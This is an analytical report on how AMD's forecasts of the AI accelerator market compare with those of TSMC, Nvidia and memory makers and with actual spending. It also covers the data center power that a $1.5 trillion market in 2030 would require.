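AMD's October 2024 forecast of $500 billion was far above what one research firm expected, but since then AMD's forecasts have stayed close to the chip manufacturer TSMC's. Nvidia was more optimistic than AMD in 2025, and by late 2026 its outlook for the next year was also more optimistic than AMD's.

TSMC is the most useful comparison because it gave a growth forecast within a few months of nearly every one of AMD's. Its forecasts cover only what chip designers pay it to make their AI chips, which excludes the designers' profit and most of the cost of memory. According to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), AI accelerators made up a "high-teens" percentage of the company's $122 billion revenue in 2025, or roughly $21 billion to $23 billion. Buyers spent $155 billion to $199 billion on accelerators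 that year, so TSMC received about 10% to 15% of that spending. If that share holds steady, TSMC's growth rates can be compared with AMD's, although the dollar amounts cannot.

### TSMC's forecasts in 2023 and 2024

Five weeks after AMD's first forecast in June 2023, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that revenue from AI processors for servers would grow at "close to 50%" a year for five years (TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023)). AMD's forecast of $150 billion by 2027 implied a similar rate, 49.5% a year for four years.

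Wei also expected AI processors to rise from about 6% of TSMC's revenue to a "low-teens" percentage. If AI revenue grew 50% a year from 2023 and total revenue grew at the 15% to 20% a year TSMC expected, the AI share would be higher, at 18% to 23% after five years. Counterpoint Research gave the forecast period as 2022 to 2027, which could explain the difference, since AI processors were probably a smaller part of TSMC's revenue in 2022.

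TSMC soon raised its forecast for the share. In January 2024 an analyst asked Wei about a new figure, a high-teens percentage within five years, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. By April, Fierce Electronics reported, Wei expected the share to exceed 20% by 2028. But he still forecast growth of 50% a year, which would itself bring a 6% share to about 20%. The higher forecasts are therefore weak evidence that TSMC had become more optimistic.

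In December 2023, AMD raised the annual market growth rate in its forecast from 49.5% to 72.7%. This differed more from TSMC's forecast growth rate at the time than any other AMD forecast did. The next year's results supported AMD's higher forecast. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, had expected the company's AI revenue to more than double in 2024, and it more than tripled.

### Futurum's forecast and the $500 billion

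Daniel Newman of Futurum Group called AMD's October 2024 forecast of $500 billion the largest he knew of. His firm had expected sales of data center GPUs to grow 30% a year from 2023 to 2028, about half AMD's rate for all accelerators. To estimate what the $500 billion contained, Newman (2024), in *Unpacking AMD's $500 Billion AI Accelerator Forecast*, set aside about $15 billion for networking chips and divided the other $485 billion among three categories.

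The table applies his percentages for 2023 to AMD's $45 billion estimate for that year. The last column shows how fast each category would have to grow to reach the value he gave it.

| | 2023, $ billion | Growth Futurum forecast | Newman's 2028 value, $ billion | Growth required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 33 | 30% | 291 | 54% |
| Custom chips and cloud instances | 3 | 31–35% | 136 | 119% |
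| CPUs for AI servers | 9 | 28% | 58 | 45% |

At Futurum's own growth rates, the $45 billion would have become about $165 billion in 2028, a third of AMD's figure. Newman started from AMD's total and assigned each category enough growth to reach it, so his breakdown doesn't independently support the $500 billion.

Newman was probably also wrong about part of the scope. He read the figure as covering GPUs, custom chips, CPUs and DPUs, counting chips rather than systems. AMD mentioned only accelerators on its October slide, as Su had in her January 2024 definition. If CPUs and networking chips belonged in the total, AMD was forecasting only about $427 billion of accelerators. Newman's second category also seems to include computing that cloud companies rent out, which is not a chip sale.

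Futurum forecast that GPU sales would grow 30% a year, enough to multiply them by 3.7 in five years, but Nvidia's accelerator sales more than quadrupled in two years. Even the breakdown based on AMD's higher total put Nvidia's GPU sales at $250 billion in 2028, and Nvidia is on course to sell about that much in 2026.

### AMD and TSMC over the same years

TSMC replaced its 50% forecast in January 2025. Wei expected AI accelerator revenue to grow by a mid-40s percentage a year from 2024 to 2029. He also dropped CPUs from the 2023 definition of AI accelerators. On Energy's *TSMC's AI Accelerator Revenue Set to Skyrocket* quotes the new definition, which covers AI GPUs, custom AI chips and the controller chips for HBM.

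TSMC forecast that growth in its AI revenue would slow over the five years, although Taipei Times (2025) wrote that it would "quicken". TSMC expected this revenue to double in 2025, after more than tripling in 2024. Growth would then have to fall to about 34% a year to average 45% over the whole period. Even so, Morningstar calculated that AI chips would rise from 15% of TSMC's revenue to half of the revenue it expected TSMC to have in 2029.

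TSMC's AI revenue did not quite double in 2025. Doubling would have brought it to more than 20% of total revenue, but Wei reported a percentage in the high teens. The shortfall may reflect a shortage of manufacturing capacity more than weak demand. In October 2025, TSMC kept its long-term forecast at the mid-40s percent or higher, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Unfazed by NVIDIA GPU Curbs in China* (2025). It raised the forecast to the "mid-to-high fifties" in January 2026.

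Wei has not given a new number since. When an analyst asked him for one on 16 July 2026, a week before AMD forecast $1.4 trillion, he said only that growth was "stronger and stronger and stronger" (TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). In October, three days after Su gave a figure of nearly $1.5 trillion, Wei said the earlier rate "probably will be higher", according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

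AMD's stated growth rates went from more than 60% to about 40% and then to more than 45%. These rates make AMD seem first much bolder than TSMC and then more cautious, mostly because the forecasts start from different years and values. The table compares them over TSMC's period, 2024 to 2029, by measuring AMD's forecast growth from the $97 billion to $117 billion that buyers spent on accelerators in 2024 to the value each forecast implied for 2029.

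| AMD forecast | Implied yearly growth, 2024–2029 | TSMC's forecast for the same years |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, extended by one year | 47–53% | mid-40s (January 2025) |
| November 2025 | at most 41–47% | mid-40s or more (October 2025) |
| July 2026 | 52–58% | mid-to-high 50s (January 2026), "stronger" (July 2026) |

(The November 2025 row is a maximum because AMD's forecast then included networking chips.)

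AMD's forecasts stayed close to TSMC's on this measure. Both companies raised their forecast growth rates by roughly ten percentage points between late 2025 and mid-2026, TSMC about six months before AMD. The comparison is inexact because higher memory prices and wider margins for chip designers increase the market AMD forecasts but not TSMC's revenue.

### Forecasts for memory

TechRadar's *Micron wants a bigger slice of the $100 billion HBM market* reports that the memory maker Micron forecast in December 2024 that the HBM market would quadruple by 2028, from $16 billion in 2024. That is growth of 41% a year, well below the 61.9% AMD had forecast for accelerators two months earlier. Su had said that each accelerator would carry more memory, which suggests that HBM sales would grow at least as fast as accelerator sales.

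Again, much of the difference comes from the starting value. AMD's forecast implied an accelerator market of $73 billion in 2024, but buyers spent at least $97 billion. If accelerator sales also quadrupled from their actual 2024 level, they would reach $390 billion to $470 billion in 2028, not far below AMD's $500 billion.

The two forecasts differed much more about the years after 2028. Micron expected HBM sales to exceed $100 billion by 2030, more than 6.25 times the 2024 level. If accelerator sales grew by the same multiple, they would reach about $610 billion to $730 billion. AMD's forecast, extended to 2030 at its own growth rate, would have reached $1.31 trillion. Micron's figure was a minimum, but it suggests that growth would slow as the market got larger, which AMD's single growth rate can't show.

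In June 2026, TrendForce (2026) raised its estimate of that year's memory sales from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion, more than it had previously expected for 2027. The estimate covers all memory, including the chips in phones and PCs. TrendForce attributed the increase to AI agents and the shift from training to inference, the same reasons AMD gave a month later for its higher forecast.

Part of the increase probably comes from higher prices. When a shortage pushes memory prices up, sales can rise much faster than the number of chips. In July Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, and said TSMC would not suddenly raise its own prices four- or fivefold. TSMC's forecasts are therefore better evidence of how many accelerators the industry expects to make.

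### Nvidia's $3 trillion to $4 trillion

Nvidia's Jensen Huang predicted in August 2025 that spending on AI infrastructure would reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion by the end of the decade, according to Tech Edition's *Nvidia CEO says AI spending boom is only beginning*. Some reports left it unclear whether he meant yearly spending or the total over five years. Barchart described a market that would "scale into" that size over a five-year horizon, and said the four largest cloud companies had already doubled their capital expenditure to $600 billion. A five-year total of that size would average only $600 billion to $800 billion a year for all buyers, too little growth to count as a boom. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, settled the question in May 2026 by giving the figure as yearly spending (Mindplex's *Nvidia CEO's $4 Trillion AI Spending Forecast* (2026)).

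If Nvidia's range covers networked clusters but not buildings, it implies about $1.3 trillion to $1.7 trillion of accelerators. AMD's November 2025 forecast implied at most $940 billion, clearly below that range. In July 2026 AMD raised its forecast to $1.4 trillion, which is within the range. Nvidia kept its range the same over those months.

Mindplex contrasted Huang's $4 trillion forecast with Wall Street's average forecast of $1.03 trillion for hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2028, as compiled by Laura Martin of the investment bank Needham. The comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because Huang's figure is for 2030 and covers every kind of buyer. Hyperscalers account for about 56% of Nvidia's data center sales. If they made up the same share of all spending, $1.03 trillion from them would mean about $1.8 trillion in total in 2028. Growth of 28% a year would bring that total to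 $3 trillion in 2030, while reaching $4 trillion would require growth of 47% a year.

AMD's July path implies $643 billion of accelerators in 2028. If hyperscalers bought 56% of them, they would spend $360 billion, or 35% of the capital expenditure that Wall Street analysts expected in May 2026. Accelerators can't exceed about 42% of capital expenditure, even before the cost of land and buildings. Hyperscalers also buy nearly all custom chips, so their share of accelerators is probably higher than 56%. AMD's forecast was therefore near the upper limit of what was consistent with the analysts' forecasts.

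### Nvidia's outlook for 2027

Nvidia has been more specific about the near future. In March 2026 it expected $1 trillion of orders for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems through 2027 (Raghunath, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Raises Chip Revenue Forecast to $1 Trillion*). Its previous figure was $500 billion, though some of the increase may come from a later end date.

In November, Nvidia raised its forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, to about 75% (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*, 2026). Kress, Nvidia's CFO, repeated the figure on 1 December and said that demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, 2026).

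Under this outlook, AMD's July forecast for 2027 looks low. Nvidia's data center revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $393 billion, based on three reported quarters and its forecast for the fourth. Growth of 75% would bring that to about $690 billion the following fiscal year. If compute makes up 75% to 80% of that revenue, and accelerators make up at least 85% of compute, Nvidia alone would sell $440 billion to $550 billion of accelerators. The figure for calendar 2027 would be a few percent lower. AMD's July forecast implies $436 billion for all sellers combined.

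AMD may have expected the fastest growth in the first years, which would make the two forecasts compatible. If the whole market reached $550 billion in 2027, it would need to grow only 37% a year to reach $1.4 trillion in 2030. If AMD did not expect faster early growth, its forecast for 2027 was out of date within four months. Nvidia also sells accelerators and has as much reason as AMD to encourage investors with its outlook.

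### What agreement among forecasters can show

The main revisions since late 2025 were similar in size.

| Forecast | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD: accelerators in 2030 | at most $940 billion (November 2025) | $1.4 trillion (July 2026) | at least 49% |
| TSMC: AI accelerator revenue in 2029 | about 6.4 times 2024 (October 2025) | 8.9–9.8 times 2024 (January 2026) | 40–54% |
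| TrendForce: all memory in 2026 | $552 billion | $889 billion (June 2026) | 61% |
| Nvidia: AI infrastructure by 2030 | $3–4 trillion (August 2025) | $3–4 trillion (May 2026) | none |

These four forecasts draw on many of the same buyers, so they are not independent estimates of demand. Futurum Group argued that AMD's July forecast was more than "typical keynote inflation" because it drew on AMD's work with OpenAI and Anthropic. Futurum discloses that it does paid work for companies it writes about. Wei said in January 2026 that cloud companies, mostly his customers' customers, were asking TSMC directly for capacity. When a cloud company plans to buy more, it tells Nvidia, AMD and TSMC, and all three may then raise their forecasts.

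TSMC makes its own estimate of demand, which is lower than its customers' combined figures. Wei told analysts in July that he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth", because every chief executive has to be aggressive. TSMC also checks whether customers' data centers are being built, so that its chips don't end up in storage. In October Wei said that TSMC had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at US data centers, and that the results were good (张, in *台积电法说会*).

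TSMC also bases its own spending on its forecast. In July it raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. In October it left that budget unchanged but raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from slightly above 40% to 44%, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported. For 2027, Goldman Sachs forecasts capital spending of $85 billion and UBS forecasts $90 billion, while the average in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion.

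TSMC's forecast agrees with AMD's, so AMD probably didn't invent its growth rate to impress investors. AMD probably didn't count the same orders several times either, since TSMC looks for that mistake.

Agreement among forecasters doesn't mean they are right. In the summer of 2023, AMD and TSMC both expected growth of about 50% a year, which would have made the accelerator market 2.25 times as large by 2025. It became about 4.5 times as large. Both forecasts were too low, but forecasters could as easily all be too high. Wei allowed for something like this in July 2026, when he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he was not sure whether there would be a dip along the way.

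## Each forecast set against the spending that followed

None of the end years in AMD's first three forecasts has arrived, so this section compares spending with the path each forecast implied. In 2025, buyers spent two to three times as much on AI accelerators as the June 2023 forecast implied. The December 2023 and October 2024 forecasts were closer, and whether they were too low at all depends on the growth path assumed between their start and end years.

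The table shows the market size each forecast implied for each year, assuming constant growth, followed by the low and high totals from sellers' accounts. All figures are in billions of dollars, and the 2026 totals are full-year estimates.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 forecast | 30 | 45 | 67 | 100 | 150 | – | – |
| December 2023 forecast | 45 | 78 | 134 | 232 | 400 | – | – |
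| October 2024 forecast | 45 | 73 | 118 | 191 | 309 | 500 | – |
| July 2026 forecast | – | – | 200 | 295 | 436 | 643 | 1,400 |
| Actual spending, low total | 33 | 97 | 155 | 275 | – | – | – |
| Actual spending, high total | 44 | 117 | 199 | 405 | – | – | – |

### The size of the errors

In July 2026 AMD put the 2025 market at about $200 billion. That is 3.0 times what the first forecast implied for 2025, 1.5 times what the second implied and 1.7 times what the third implied. The next table instead divides the spending totals from sellers' accounts by the forecast, so 1.0 would be an exact match.

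| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 forecast | 2.2–2.6 | 2.3–3.0 | 2.7–4.0 |
| December 2023 forecast | 1.2–1.5 | 1.2–1.5 | 1.2–1.7 |
| October 2024 forecast | 1.3–1.6 | 1.3–1.7 | 1.4–2.1 |

All three forecasts were too low in every year, whichever total is used. The choice of total matters most for the December 2023 forecast. Spending in 2025 was about 15% above that forecast's path on the low total and almost 50% above it on the high total. An error of 15% would be a good result in a market that grew about four and a half times in two years.

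The high total is probably the fairer one to use. In December 2023 AMD estimated that year's market at $45 billion, close to the high total of $44 billion and well above the low total of $33 billion. AMD was therefore either including roughly the same spending as the high total or overestimating the market.

Comparing growth instead of dollars avoids much of this problem, because a seller or product that AMD leaves out every year has little effect on the growth rate. Spending in 2025 was 4.5 to 4.7 times its 2023 level, depending on the total used. The December 2023 forecast implied a multiple of 3.0, and the October 2024 forecast implied 2.6. The actual multiple was 1.5 to 1.6 times the one implied by the December forecast and 1.7 to 1.8 times the one implied by the October forecast. These ratios are close to the errors on AMD's own figure.

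The June 2023 forecast started too low and grew too slowly. AMD's estimate of $30 billion for 2023 was 10% to 30% below what buyers spent that year, and the forecast implied 2.2-fold growth by 2025, half as much as the market grew. Even on the low total, spending passed $150 billion in 2025, two years before AMD expected. Spending would have to fall by 45% to 63% in 2027 to match the forecast.

Most of the error in the next two forecasts comes from 2024, when buyers spent 2.7 to 2.9 times as much as in 2023. The December forecast implied 1.7 times as much. Growth in 2025 was 60% to 70%, close to the rates in both forecasts. It has sped up again in 2026, to between 77% and 104%, so the gap between the forecasts and actual spending is widening.

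Assuming constant annual growth, the October 2024 forecast was less accurate than the one it replaced, although AMD had ten more months of information. The Next Platform noticed at the time that AMD had lowered its forecast growth rate even though AMD and Nvidia were increasing GPU sales faster. Constant growth gives $73 billion for 2024, a year that was more than three-quarters over when Su presented the forecast, but buyers spent at least $97 billion. AMD is very unlikely to have believed the $73 billion figure, since Nvidia had already reported several months of that year's sales. AMD probably kept its old estimate for 2023, chose a new figure for 2028 and calculated the growth rate between them.

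Converge Digest reported that AMD was still using that starting point a year later. It implied 2025 sales of $118 billion for all sellers combined, which Nvidia's accelerators alone were by then on course to exceed.

Cumulative spending is also ahead of AMD's forecasts. The Next Platform used those forecasts to fill in yearly figures along two paths, which add up to between $700 billion and $900 billion by the end of 2027. According to the sellers' accounts, buyers will have spent $560 billion to $765 billion by the end of 2026. Even if the lower total is right, they would need to spend only about $330 billion in 2027 to reach $889 billion, the total for the higher path.

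### Different paths to the same end value

The errors above were calculated using a constant growth rate, which matters less for the first forecast than for the other two. Even with growth by the same dollar amount each year, the June 2023 forecast would have been far too low, at $90 billion for 2025 and $120 billion for 2026.

The next table does the same for the second and third forecasts, in billions of dollars. The third row shows the invented path with slowing growth, which matches both of AMD's end values.

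| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 forecast, equal yearly steps | 134 | 223 | 311 |
| October 2024 forecast, equal yearly steps | 136 | 227 | 318 |
| Both end values, slowing growth | 90 | 167 | 266 |
| Actual spending | 97–117 | 155–199 | 275–405 |

If the market is assumed to grow in equal yearly steps, both forecasts were too high for 2024 and 2025, and estimates of 2026 spending are some above and some below the forecasts. If growth is assumed to slow, both were slightly low for 2024 and about right for 2025. The choice of assumed growth path can therefore make AMD look too cautious, too bold or accurate.

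Slowing market growth may be closer to what AMD had in mind than constant growth. Constellation Research's *AMD sees big growth over next 3 to 5 years* reports that Su told investors in November 2025 that AMD had less visibility into the later years of its forecasts than the near ones. She expected AMD's AI revenue to grow faster than its 80% target at first. She was describing AMD's sales, not the whole market, and she spoke a year after the $500 billion forecast, but a company that expects its own growth to slow probably expects the same of its market.

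Each forecast can also be tested by calculating how fast spending would have to grow from its actual level to reach the end value, which requires no assumption about past years. When Su gave the $500 billion forecast for 2028, spending had to grow 44% to 51% a year from its 2024 level to reach it. Spending grew faster than that in both of the next two years, so it now has to grow only 11% to 35% a year.

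The $400 billion forecast for 2027 is also close. Buyers will spend slightly more than that in 2026 if the high total is right, while spending would have to rise 45% in 2027 to reach it from the low total. Nvidia's outlook for its next fiscal year implies that Nvidia alone will sell more than $400 billion of accelerators. If Nvidia is right, spending in 2027 will pass AMD's forecast for that year and come close to its forecast for 2028.

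By this test, the two forecasts look low, but less so than if growth is assumed to be constant. Neither has been proved wrong yet, because a sharp fall in spending could still bring the market back to AMD's figures or below them. Su's June 2025 forecast that the market would exceed $500 billion in 2028 will be wrong only if spending that year doesn't exceed that amount.

### Whether AMD changed what it counts

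These comparisons are fair only if AMD kept counting the same things, and its two most recent estimates for 2025 raise some doubt that it did. In slides shown to investors in November 2025, AMD estimated the whole data center market, including server CPUs and networking chips, at about $200 billion for 2025 and forecast growth of more than 40% a year, to more than $1 trillion in 2030 (Su, 2025). In July 2026, AMD estimated the 2025 market for accelerators alone at about $200 billion, and for server CPUs at another $26 billion.

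(The slide's $200 billion is higher than the $186 billion implied by the rounded figures. It fits AMD's growth rate only if the 2030 value was at least $1.08 trillion, which "more than $1 trillion" allows.)

AMD's estimate of 2025 server CPU sales did not change between November and July. Its November forecast of $60 billion in 2030, with growth of 18% a year, implies $26 billion in 2025, the same as on the July slide. The November figures left about $174 billion for accelerators and networking chips together, while in July AMD counted $200 billion for accelerators alone. The accelerator estimate therefore rose by about $26 billion plus the value of the networking chips.

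Strong sales late in 2025 could explain some of this. AMD's event was on 11 November, before Nvidia reported its results for August to October. If AMD had assumed that Nvidia's data center sales would stay at their May–July level for the rest of the year, Nvidia would have beaten that assumption by about $24 billion. AMD probably expected some growth, though, because it was describing rapid growth at the time. If it had guessed the August–October quarter correctly and expected no growth after that, Nvidia would have beaten the assumption by about $7 billion.

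Rounding could explain more of the difference. In July AMD forecast a 2030 market of $1.4 trillion and a growth rate of more than 45%. If the true rate was between 45% and 50%, the 2025 value was between $184 billion and $218 billion. At the bottom of that range, accelerators and server CPUs together come to $210 billion, which almost rounds to "about $200 billion".

AMD's other figures show how loosely it can round. In November it forecast growth of more than 60% a year for its data center business, more than 10% for the rest of the company and more than 35% overall. The Next Platform objected that this did not seem mathematically possible, because the first two rates would push the total well above 35%. They imply total growth of about 38% a year over three years and 42% over five. The targets are compatible only because each is a minimum, and "more than 35%" understated the implied total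 by several percentage points.

AMD's figures for the CPU market are no more exact. Its July slide listed the 2025 value as about $26 billion, while Su called it a $25 billion market in *Advancing AI 2026*, her keynote at the same event. After Su's October keynote, 张 (2026), in *苏姿丰将2026年称为“推理之年”*, gave a figure of about $20 billion for the market a year earlier. Similar imprecision in either of the $200 billion figures would account for most of the gap.

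The remaining possibility is that AMD widened its definition. In *AMD postQ*, an analysis for Visible Alpha, Sharma (2026) described the $1.4 trillion as the market for AI accelerators "and system", which might mean that AMD had begun to count whole racks. AMD now sells racks, so the change would make sense. But the label on AMD's slide mentions only accelerators, and the 2025 value is too low to include racks. Buyers spent $155 billion to $199 billion on the chips alone that year. At the 2024 ratio of server cost to chip cost, the servers that held them would have cost $310 billion to $400 billion, far more than AMD's $200 billion. AMD could have included racks only in the 2030 value, but then it would have calculated its growth rate from two different markets.

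Smaller changes are harder to rule out. Adding Nvidia's 2025 networking revenue of $29 billion raises the low and high totals to $184 billion and $228 billion. Valuing Google's and Amazon's custom chips at Nvidia's profit margin would instead add about $21 billion. AMD's $200 billion is compatible with either change, but also with no change, since the high total is already $199 billion.

Late sales and rounding together can explain the whole difference, so AMD need not have changed its definition. If it did, the change was modest. The table divides three estimates of 2025 spending by each forecast to show how much a change in definition could matter. The middle row uses AMD's November estimate, excluding server CPUs but still including some networking.

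| 2025 spending, $ billion | June 2023 forecast | December 2023 forecast | October 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, July 2026: 200 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| AMD, November 2025, without CPUs: 174 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Sellers' accounts, low total: 155 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Changes in scope could therefore make the second and third forecasts look much worse than they were, but could not turn an underestimate into an overestimate.

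The starting value also affects AMD's newest forecast. If the market AMD has in mind was $155 billion in 2025, it would have to grow 55% a year, instead of 47.6%, to reach $1.4 trillion in 2030. A higher estimate for 2025 therefore makes the new forecast look easier to reach, though it also makes AMD's old forecasts look worse.

The November slide also affects the estimate of AMD's last increase, which was at least 49% if the November total was exactly $1 trillion. If the total was $1.08 trillion, accelerators accounted for up to $1.02 trillion of it, and the increase was at least 38%.

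With the slide's figures, the forecast for 2028 also no longer looks like a cut. Growth of 40% a year from $200 billion gives $549 billion for all data center silicon in 2028. Subtracting $43 billion for server CPUs leaves $506 billion for accelerators and networking, almost the same as the $500 billion AMD had earlier forecast for accelerators. AMD may simply have kept that figure and extended the forecast by two years.

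### From $500 billion to $1.4 trillion

Most of the increase from $500 billion to $1.4 trillion comes from the later end year. The $500 billion forecast is for 2028 and the $1.4 trillion forecast is for 2030, though Futurum Group wrote that Su had "raised" the first to the second. The July forecast implies $643 billion for 2028, so $143 billion of the $900 billion increase comes from a higher forecast for that year and $757 billion from two more years of growth.

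Extending the old forecast to 2030 first, at its own growth rate, gives $1.31 trillion and changes the split slightly. The two extra years then account for $810 billion of the increase and the higher path for $90 billion. The later end year accounts for 84% to 90% of the increase, depending on the method.

On AMD's new path, the $500 billion was 22% too low for 2028, which is a much smaller correction than the headline figures suggest.

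If the market instead grew by the same dollar amount each year, it would reach $920 billion in 2028, and the higher path would account for $420 billion of the increase, almost half. But that path requires spending of $440 billion in 2026, more than the highest estimate for the year.

### Published judgments of AMD's record

Most commentators compare the forecasts with one another or question whether they are too high. The Next Platform came closest to checking them against actual spending in November 2025, when it listed all of AMD's accelerator forecasts to date and put Nvidia's data center sales, adjusted to calendar years, next to a model of AMD's revenue. However, it used these figures to project AMD's future sales and did not assess the accuracy of the old forecasts. Its model assumed that 2026, 2027 and 2030 would be particularly good years for growth, and so far 2026 has been.

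In *AMD's AI Accelerator Business* (February 2025), Lyons asked whether the 60% growth rate AMD forecast for the market was too ambitious. He wrote that the forecast could hurt AMD as well as help it, because it led investors to expect similar growth from AMD's Instinct GPUs. AMD had just stopped reporting Instinct revenue separately, and some investors took this as a sign that sales were disappointing.

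Growth of 60% was about right or slightly low for the market in 2025, but much too high for AMD. Its GPU sales of more than $5 billion in 2024 and an estimated $6.2 billion in 2025 imply growth of at most 24%. The investors Lyons described had good reason to doubt AMD's sales, but they could infer little about the market from them.

Su has said that the forecasts were closer to right than wrong and, later, that the $500 billion forecast was conservative. Both judgments are defensible for the forecasts of December 2023 and October 2024, but not for the first forecast of $150 billion, which spending passed two years early.

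### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Only one year of AMD's November 2025 forecast can be compared with spending so far, and spending is running above the forecast. The forecast starts at $200 billion in 2025 and grows 40% a year, which implies $280 billion for all data center silicon in 2026, or about $249 billion without server CPUs. Buyers will probably spend at least $275 billion on accelerators alone, not counting networking chips. This is weak evidence about 2030, especially since Su expected the fastest growth to come early.

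The July 2026 forecast is harder to test. Its growth path implies $295 billion for 2026, which falls within the range of estimates, $275 billion to $405 billion. Comparing growth rates is again more informative, because AMD may define the market differently from either total. Spending is on course to grow 77% to 104% this year. At that rate, AMD's own figure of $200 billion for 2025 would grow to between $355 billion and $407 billion, which is 20% to 38% more than the path implies.

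AMD had half a year of results when it made this forecast, so it probably knew that 2026 would be well above $295 billion. If so, AMD expects growth to slow considerably after 2026, and the constant-growth values for 2027 and 2028 are lower than what it expects for those years. Spending above $436 billion in 2027 would then not show that AMD's forecast for 2030 was too low.

Major results for only one quarter fall almost entirely after the July forecast. Nvidia's data center revenue rose 21% in the quarter to October from the previous quarter, about twice the quarterly growth implied by AMD's forecast. AMD's own GPU sales were also growing quickly before the forecast. Sharma put them at $2.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, about three times the figure a year earlier. That is still a small fraction of Nvidia's sales, and AMD's growth partly reflects a weak second quarter in 2025.

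Su's October forecast of nearly $1.5 trillion is less than two months old, and no large chip seller has yet reported results for a quarter that began after she gave it.

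## What $1.5 trillion a year by 2030 would require

The accelerator market would have to grow by 49.6% a year to get from about $200 billion in 2025 to $1.5 trillion in 2030. At that rate it would reach $299 billion in 2026. Estimates for that year based on sellers' accounts range from $275 billion to $405 billion, so spending is probably already ahead of the required pace. The table shows the growth still needed from the low, middle and high estimates, with amounts in billions of dollars.

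| Estimate for 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 275 | 420 | 642 | 982 | 1,500 | 53% |
| Middle | 340 | 493 | 714 | 1,035 | 1,500 | 45% |
| High | 405 | 562 | 779 | 1,081 | 1,500 | 39% |

The middle estimate seems the best single figure. Deloitte expected sales of chips specialized for inference, many of them custom, to rise from over $20 billion in 2025 to at least $50 billion in 2026. That would put the total slightly above $340 billion.

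The growth needed looks easier to achieve in 2027 than in later years. If the whole market grew 75% in 2027, as Nvidia expects its own revenue to do, it would reach $595 billion and then need to grow only 36% a year to reach $1.5 trillion by 2030. But on the middle path, spending rises by $465 billion in 2030 alone, more than the highest estimate for all of 2026.

### Power

Dividing the forecast by accelerator spending per gigawatt of data center gives the power it would require. Bernstein Research published figures for this calculation in October 2026, as 张 reported. A rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system holds 72 GPUs at about $55,000 each and about $0.7 million of HBM, for a total of $4.66 million. A 1-gigawatt data center can power about 3,557 of these racks, or $16.6 billion of accelerators, and would cost $39.5 billion in all.

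The table repeats the calculation for three other systems. Its last row uses Nvidia's own figures.

| System | Accelerators per gigawatt, $ billion | Whole data center per gigawatt, $ billion | Gigawatts for $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 16.6 | 39.5 | 90 |
| Google TPU v7 | 16.5 | 39.0 | 91 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño (custom chip) | 12.5 | 34.6 | 120 |
| AMD Helios | 10.9 | 35.7 | 138 |
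| Vera Rubin, Nvidia's figures | 26–32 | 60 | 47–59 |

Huang said on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Nvidia could sell $40 billion of equipment per gigawatt of Vera Rubin, out of a total cost of $60 billion. The last row counts 64% to 80% of that $40 billion as accelerators, in line with the shares estimated for Nvidia's 2026 revenue. The $40 billion is probably an upper limit because it includes Groq accelerators, which Huang said most data centers would not use.

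Bernstein's figures are uncertain too. Its TPU price is nearly double Epoch AI's estimate of what Google pays. *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (卜, 2026) reports that in June Bernstein put a gigawatt of Vera Rubin at $47.3 billion. Bernstein cut that estimate by a sixth in four months, mainly because it expected cheaper memory and counted less storage.

To spend $1.5 trillion on accelerators in 2030 at Bernstein's price for Vera Rubin, buyers would have to install about 90 gigawatts of them. Bernstein estimates that the accelerators shipped in 2025 needed 27 gigawatts, and expects 35.5 gigawatts in 2026 and 43.3 gigawatts in 2027. If shipments kept growing at 22% a year, the rate forecast for 2027, they would reach 79 gigawatts in 2030. Reaching $1.5 trillion would then take $19 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $9.6 billion in 2026.

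(The $9.6 billion is lower than any figure in the table. Shipments include older and cheaper chips, but Bernstein may also have overestimated their power needs. Its 27 gigawatts for 2025 works out at only $6 billion to $7 billion of accelerators each.)

The forecast therefore requires buyers to install a little over twice as many gigawatts as in 2026 and to spend twice as much on accelerators per gigawatt. Nvidia's figures make the second doubling more plausible. Its possible sales per gigawatt rose from $18 billion for Hopper to $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, and Huang expected the next generation to bring in more. When power is scarce, buyers have good reason to use the most productive chips they can get.

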